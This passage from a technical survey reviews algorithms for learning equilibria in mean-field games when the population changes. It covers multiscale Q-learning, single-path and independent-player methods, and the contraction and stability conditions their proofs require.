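These theorems bound the number of samples needed, but not the computing time. Even with a perfectly learned model, the analyst has to find its equilibrium, which can be PPAD-complete when players respond to many features of the population. Light's method makes this step easy when there is one interaction variable, but its guarantee requires an accurate best response at every midpoint. The theorems suggest that a good model can be learned without visiting every state, but they do not provide a practical algorithm for doing so.

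## Learning when the population cannot be held fixed

Light's bisection requires the analyst to hold m fixed, which is usually impossible in a live market because all the players learn at once. The aggregate moves as they change their behaviour, so what a player learned last month may no longer be true.

How players can learn in such a market depends on what they observe. The survey *Mean-Field Learning* (2012) distinguishes players who know their own payoff function and see the previous period's aggregate from players who see only their own, possibly noisy, payoffs. The first group can best-respond to the last aggregate, but this can produce the cycles described earlier. Most newer methods avoid large jumps by changing the policy and the population estimate together in small steps.

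### Two learning rates

Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Game and Control*, follow one simulated player. The learner keeps a Q-table and an estimate μ of the population distribution, and repeats four steps:

1. Choose an action with the logit rule, using the current Q-table.
2. Observe the payoff and the next state x′, both generated as if the population were μ.
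3. Move the estimate slightly towards the new state: μ ← (1 − ρ_μ)μ + ρ_μ δ(x′), where δ(x′) puts all its weight on x′.
4. Update the Q-value of the chosen action with step size ρ_Q.

In the entry game with λ = 0.1 and an estimated share of m = 0.5, a player with accurate Q-values enters with probability 0.73. If ρ_μ = 0.001, the estimate rises to 0.5005 when the player enters and falls to 0.4995 when it stays out, an average increase of 0.00023. In general, the average change in this game is ρ_μ(F(m) − m), so the method is a sample-based version of damped repeated best response.

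The population estimate must change much more slowly than the Q-values for the Q-values to stay accurate. Angiuli and colleagues use step sizes of 1/(1 + n)^0.55 for the Q-values and 1/(1 + n)^0.85 for the population, where n is the number of visits to the current state-action pair. After 10,000 visits, these are about 0.0063 and 0.0004. The ratio of the first to the second keeps growing, so the Q-values eventually adjust as if the population were fixed.

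### Equilibrium or social optimum

If the population estimate moves faster than the Q-values, the method looks for the social optimum, the policy that is best for the population as a whole, instead of the equilibrium. The estimate adjusts to each policy before the learner has finished evaluating it, so the learner evaluates how well the policy does when everyone adopts it. In the entry game, players earn an average of m(0.6 − m) per period, where m is the share who enter. This is zero at the equilibrium of m = 0.6 and reaches its maximum of 0.09 at m = 0.3.

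Angiuli and colleagues test both cases in a game with two states, 0 and 1. A player chooses whether to stay or move, and ends up in the other state from the one chosen with probability 0.01. Each period, a player's cost is 5 times the share of players in state 0, plus 1 if the player is in state 1. No single player can change that share, so each prefers state 0. In equilibrium, 99 per cent of players are in state 0 and the average cost is 4.96 per period. If 99 per cent were in state 1 instead, the average cost would be 1.04.

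The learned share in state 0 is about 0.99 when the population estimate is on the slower rate and about 0.01 when the rates are reversed. The Q-values are less accurate in the first case. After 10,000 steps, the preferred action is correct, but the learned advantage of staying in state 0 is 0.21 instead of the true 0.49.

In addition to reversed rates, the proof of convergence to the social optimum requires a separate population estimate for every state-action pair, four in this example. Each describes the population that would result if everyone took that action in that state and otherwise followed the current policy.

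### The stability condition

The proof for the equilibrium case treats the slow population estimate as a continuous flow. Angiuli and colleagues assume that this flow has a globally asymptotically stable equilibrium, meaning a single resting point that it converges to from every starting distribution.

This requirement is weaker than contraction. In the entry game, the flow is dm/dt = F(m) − m, which always converges to the equilibrium, even when repeated best responses cycle. The flow is simple because a player's next state does not depend on its current one. When it does, as in the capacity game, the flow depends on the whole distribution and stability is much harder to check.

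A contraction would guarantee stability, but only with extreme regularization. In the two-state test, the sufficient condition that Angiuli and colleagues derive requires λ to exceed 500, and they use 0.002. They instead verify stability directly, which is easy because the population adds the same cost to every choice, so the best response never changes. Repeated best response would therefore reach the equilibrium in one round. The test shows that the learning rates can select between the two solutions, but not that the method works in games where repeated best response fails.

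The theorem also requires every state to be reachable from every other in one period, whatever the player does. The smallest such transition probability, multiplied by the number of states, must exceed a bound on how strongly transitions respond to the population. The entry game meets this condition only if actions sometimes fail, for instance if players end up in the wrong state 1 per cent of the time.

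The exact equilibrium can also be recovered from the smoothed one if there is an equilibrium in which players split evenly between equally good actions. This result does not cover the entry game, because an even split would put half the players in the market, and at m = 0.5 entering is strictly better than staying out.

In the crowd game with three equilibria, the stability condition fails because two of the equilibria attract nearby populations. Slow learning may still settle at one of these two, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Light's theorem, by contrast, allows several equilibria.

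Fouque and colleagues extend this approach to continuous states and actions with an actor-critic method. It needs three learning rates, with the fastest for the critic's value estimates, a slower one for the actor's policy, and the slowest for the population estimate. The 2025 proof assumes that the actor and critic have a unique stable limit for any fixed population, and that the population itself also has one. The first assumption is strong because policy gradient methods can converge to different policies.

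The theorem also requires the critic to be a weighted sum of fixed features, so its convergence guarantee does not cover deep learning in general, even though the algorithm is written for neural networks. The last step of the proof assumes that the limiting policy is optimal, so the result depends on the actor and critic having solved the player's problem correctly.

### Learning along a single path

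Two other methods have bounds on the number of samples they need, but they assume a contraction. *Oracle-free Reinforcement Learning in Mean-Field Games along a Single Sample Path* (Zaman, Koppel and colleagues, 2022) never restarts the simulated player. It divides the player's path into episodes and changes the policy and the population estimate less and less within each one, so the learner has time to estimate Q-values and transition probabilities in a nearly constant environment. The learner updates the population estimate by applying the estimated transition matrix to it, instead of counting the player's visits to each state.

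Under these assumptions, the policies and population estimates, averaged over all episodes, come within ε of the regularized equilibrium after on the order of 1/ε⁴ transitions. Making the error ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many transitions. In a congestion game on a five-by-five grid, Zaman and colleagues used about 300 episodes of 50,000 transitions each, or about 15 million in total.

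They require only that a player can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions, and present this as weaker than requiring every policy to lead to a stable population. But their contraction assumption also applies to the one-period population update under every policy, which already implies such stability. The entry game violates this assumption for any λ, because if players repeat their last action, every population stays as it is and two different populations never get closer.

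Zhang, Chen and Di (2024), in *A Single Online Agent Can Efficiently Learn Mean Field Games*, use each observed transition to update both the Q-values and the population estimate. Both step sizes shrink at the same rate. The method works in rounds and calculates all payoffs in a round from the population estimate at the start of that round.

In one version, the player follows a fixed policy for the whole round. The population estimate then reflects that policy while the Q-values reflect a new one, so each round advances two separate calculations. In the other version, the player changes its policy as it learns, and the population estimate changes with it.

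If each exact round shrinks the distance to equilibrium by a factor of 1 − κ, the method needs on the order of 1/(κ³ε²) transitions, ignoring logarithms and constants that depend on the game. This grows more slowly with accuracy than the bound of Zaman and colleagues. But the second version also requires a policy that barely reacts to the Q-values. In the entry game with β = 0.9, this requires λ to exceed 560, at which point players choose almost uniformly at random.

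Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a ring road with 50 locations and 50 speeds, and on a road network with 75 edges. Both tests have far less regular structure than the proof requires, but they report results comparable to repeated best response with a known model. *Graphon Mean Field Games with a Representative Player* (2024) applies the same double use of samples to games in which a player's label determines how strongly it interacts with others, which requires separate Q-table entries for each label.

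Qiaomin Xie and colleagues proposed an earlier method of this kind in 2021, called "learning while playing". In each round, the method improves the policy once and adjusts the population estimate slightly, without first learning a full best response. Light lists their proof among those that rely on a contraction.

All these single-player methods still need a simulator that generates payoffs and transitions for the learner's current estimate of the population. "Oracle-free" means that the learner does not need a separate source that reports how the population would behave under a given policy. Yardim, Cayci and colleagues (2022) point out in *Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games* that the algorithm of Zaman and colleagues still manipulates the population.

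### Many players who learn independently

Yardim and colleagues remove this requirement by simulating the game with N players. The algorithm can choose the players' policies but cannot place players in particular states or set the aggregate, so payoffs and transitions depend on the other players' actual states.

The players first keep their policies fixed and estimate the value of each action from a single run of the game. They then shift some probability towards the better actions, with a regularization term that discourages extreme policies. With this update, called policy mirror ascent, the players don't need to compute a full best response. Yardim and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction if the regularization is strong enough relative to the other constants of the game.

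In one version, each player learns only from its own states, actions and payoffs, and doesn't need to know m or even the function M. This is the closest of these settings to a real market, but the theorem requires all players to use the same learning algorithm, which competing firms may not do.

The players need on the order of 1/ε² periods to come within ε of the regularized equilibrium, apart from an error of order 1/√N caused by random fluctuations in a finite population of N players. Reducing this error to ε takes on the order of 1/ε² players, so the total number of transitions is of order 1/ε⁴, as Zaman and colleagues note. The players have the advantage of collecting these transitions at the same time.

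The proof assumes that under any fixed policy, one period brings any two populations closer together. Yardim and colleagues guarantee this with the condition

K_s/2 + K_a/2 + K_μ < 1,

where the three constants limit how much the next-state probabilities change with a player's state, its action and the population. In the entry game, entering and staying out lead to different states with certainty, so K_a = 2 and the sum is exactly 1. A 1 per cent chance of ending up in the wrong state lowers it to 0.98.

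Patrick Benjamin and Alessandro Abate add communication to this setting. Players pass their policies to neighbours in a network and tend to adopt those that appear to perform better. The guarantee on the number of samples needed lies between those for independent players and for a central learner. Communication helps because independent players' estimates contain different errors, so their policies can diverge even though they all face the same problem.

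### Comparison with the scalar search

| Method | Who sets the aggregate | What the learner observes | Main condition | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, one variable | The analyst, who holds m fixed | Payoffs and transitions at that m | Continuity and one long-run population for each m | Converges to a regularized equilibrium, no rate |
| Angiuli and colleagues | The learner's estimate | One player's path at that estimate | A unique, globally stable limit | Converges to the regularized equilibrium, no rate |
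| Fouque and colleagues | The learner's estimate | One player's path in a continuous space | Unique stable limits for the learner and the population | Converges to an equilibrium, no rate |
| Zaman and colleagues | The learner's estimate | One player's path at that estimate | Contraction | Error ε after order 1/ε⁴ transitions |
| Zhang and colleagues | The learner's estimate, fixed within a round | One player's path at that estimate | Contraction | Error ε after order 1/ε² transitions |
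| Yardim and colleagues | The players' actual behaviour | Each player's own states, actions and payoffs | Contraction and a stable population | Error ε after order 1/ε² periods, plus order 1/√N |

Every method for a moving population needs a contraction, monotonicity or stability condition to converge. Adlakha and Johari study a learning process that needs no contraction, but it relies on complementarities and requires players to be able to compute a best response.

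These conditions exclude some ordinary economic models. The capacity game violates the one-period conditions of Angiuli, Fouque, Zaman, Yardim and their colleagues, because capacity moves by at most one level per period. The proof by Zhang and colleagues lets the population settle first, but it does not cover the game when D = 50 either, because repeated best response then cycles.

Methods that imitate gradual adjustment need some condition of this kind. Suppose three equally large groups each receive a payoff from entering of 0.5 minus the share of entrants in the previous group, with the first group responding to the third. In the only equilibrium, half of each group enters. At λ = 0.1, each group's response has a slope of −2.5 at this equilibrium. If all three shares adjust slowly towards these responses, small deviations grow in a spiral at a rate of 2.5/2 − 1 = 0.25 per unit of time.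 Smaller steps slow the spiral but do not stop it. Light's simplicial search can still find the equilibrium because it does not follow the players' adjustment, but players who adjust gradually would not stay there.

An analyst who has only records from a live market could estimate payoffs and transitions from them and run the bisection inside the fitted model, provided the records cover the values of m that the search tries. If the share of available drivers has always been between 0.4 and 0.6, the analyst can start with that interval after checking that the residual is negative at 0.4 and positive at 0.6. These records would be enough to find the equilibrium of 0.5 in Light's ridesharing game when the longest trip pays 5, but not to predict the effect of doubling that payoff, because the share then rises to 0.75, where the platform has no data.
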